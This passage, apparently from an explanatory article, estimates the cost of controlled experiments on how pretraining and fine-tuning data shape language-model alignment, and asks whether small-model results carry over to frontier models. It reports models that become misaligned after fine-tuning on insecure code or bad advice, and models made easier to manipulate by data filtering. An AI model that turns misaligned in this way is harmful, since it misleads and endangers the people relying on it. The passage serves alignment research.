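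The fall from 45% to 9% is weaker evidence of good character than it looks, because the synthetic documents describe the same situations as the test, and the held-back questions have the same format and came from the same question-writing model. When Tice and colleagues instead added stories about kind and loyal AI characters, the benefit was far smaller. The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment, which all four models developed after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports.

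Each full run, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000 at $1.75 per GPU-hour. The short variant needs about 50 GPU-hours of continued pretraining. Adding the same post-training brings the total to roughly $650, based on the speeds in the paper. These figures exclude writing the synthetic documents, which total about 11 billion tokens and would cost about $5,500 at an assumed 50 cents per million tokens.

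### What a controlled study costs

Tice and colleagues trained each model once because they could not afford repeats. Their error bars cover only changes in the wording of the questions. Training the same model again with a different seed would change its score somewhat, but nobody knows by how much. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining is fairly stable across seeds, but the two seeds in Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning study often gave conflicting results.

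The cost of a design with repeats is simple to work out:

**cost = conditions × seeds × cost per run**

Four conditions with three seeds each, at $35,000 per run, cost **4 × 3 × $35,000 = $420,000**.

The value of repeating runs depends on how much results vary between seeds. If runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points, then with three seeds per condition, a difference between two conditions must exceed about 5.7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The fall from 45% to 9% and the 14-point effect of filtering would easily exceed this threshold, but the 6-point rise from adding misaligned documents would barely exceed it. Using two seeds would save $140,000 but raise the threshold to 8.3 points, while using five would lower it to 4.0 points and bring the total cost to $700,000.

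The table prices the same twelve-run design for different experiments, without staff, data or evaluation.

| Experiment | What it can test | One run | Twelve runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning through a hosted service | Side effects of a small dataset | $86 or less | $1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter agent | Side effects of a reward | $384 | $4,600 |
| 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining, then post-training | Effects of documents added at the end | $650 | $7,800 |
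| 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | Effects of adding or removing pretraining data | $35,000 | $420,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B from scratch | The same, in a more capable model | $2.75 million | $33 million |
| Grok 4 from scratch | The same, in a frontier model of 2025 | $490 million | $5.9 billion |

The twelve-run bargaining experiment would cost about a ninetieth as much as the pretraining study, so a university laboratory could afford to run it and repeat it on a second base model. A pretraining study costing $420,000 needs a large grant or free computing time on a public supercomputer, such as Britain's Isambard, which Tice and colleagues used.

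A group can spend less by training one model per condition and then repeating only the comparisons with close results. It should decide what counts as close before seeing any results, because repeating only the disappointing ones would bias the study.

### Do results on small models hold at the frontier?

The main objection to this work is that the models are too small. By the factor-of-6 rule, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens takes about 1/22,000 of the computation used to train Grok 4. Tice and colleagues used two-choice questions partly because their models could not handle long tasks with tools, so their results cover only what a model says it would do.

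Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that tests on small models can be misleading. Across their models, the effect of training on insecure code grew with size (a correlation of 0.67), and no model below 200 billion parameters showed it with both seeds. Researchers who tested only small models on this dataset could have concluded that the training was safe. The size needed to see misalignment depends on the dataset, though, since training on bad advice was enough to misalign the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

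*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), by researchers at Arcadia Impact and Resolution, tests the late-stage version of Tice and colleagues' idea on models of up to 110 billion parameters, with up to 1 billion tokens of documents. In simple cases where the fine-tuning data fitted two motives, the documents could determine which one the model adopted. But a tiny fraction of fine-tuning data that favoured the other motive erased the effect. The failure came from harder test conditions, and it isn't clear that model size contributed. It still matters for frontier models, because their developers do much more post-training than Tice and colleagues, who used no reinforcement learning.

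Results on filtering knowledge have so far carried over better to larger models. O'Brien and colleagues reached much the same conclusion as an earlier study whose models had at most 500 million parameters, less than a thirteenth as many as theirs. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tests removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. However, a larger model may need a better classifier to label its data.

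O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because a model learns them from a small set of documents. A model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness or obedience from many sources, without precise knowledge. Two other groups found that removing toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. If this explanation is right, the filtering results are a better guide to frontier models than the 45% and 9% figures in *Alignment Pretraining* are.

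Researchers can partly test whether a result transfers to larger models by repeating the study at several sizes and looking for a trend. A model with half the parameters, trained on half the tokens, takes a quarter of the computation, and halving both again reduces it to a sixteenth. Adding these two sizes to the $420,000 study would raise its cost by 31%, to about $551,000. An effect that grows or stays constant across the three sizes is more believable than one measured once. However, a trend over a 16-fold range of computation is weak evidence for a prediction about models trained with 22,000 times more computation than the largest of the three.

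### Starting from saved checkpoints

Fully open models make part of this work cheaper, because researchers can restart training from a saved checkpoint and pay only for the remaining stages. Tice and colleagues reused O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining for their unfiltered model, which saved them most of one run. They also tried adding the synthetic documents only during the last 50 billion tokens. A run like this costs about $5,000 including post-training, a seventh of the full price.

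Luo and colleagues' two versions of Puro-2B also shared a first phase, so the second version cost $5,050 instead of $6,900.

The method also makes experiments on larger models affordable. One run of Olmo 3 32B's midtraining stage would cost about $37,000 at $2 an hour, roughly the price of training one 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. A group could use that run to test a change to the late training data of a model almost five times as large and much more capable.

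Changes made late in pretraining cannot answer every question about it. When Tice and colleagues added the misaligned documents only in the last 50 billion tokens, the model was more misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered one, unlike the model trained on them from the start. An experiment on early exposure has to begin at an early checkpoint, so it saves less than a late change does.

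No comparable checkpoints exist for the leading closed models. Several of their developers had said by August 2025 that they filter harmful material out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published exactly what it removed or how it measured the result. Even evaluators inside these companies would need a second version of the model, trained without the filtering, to learn what the filtering changed, and only the developer could afford to train one.
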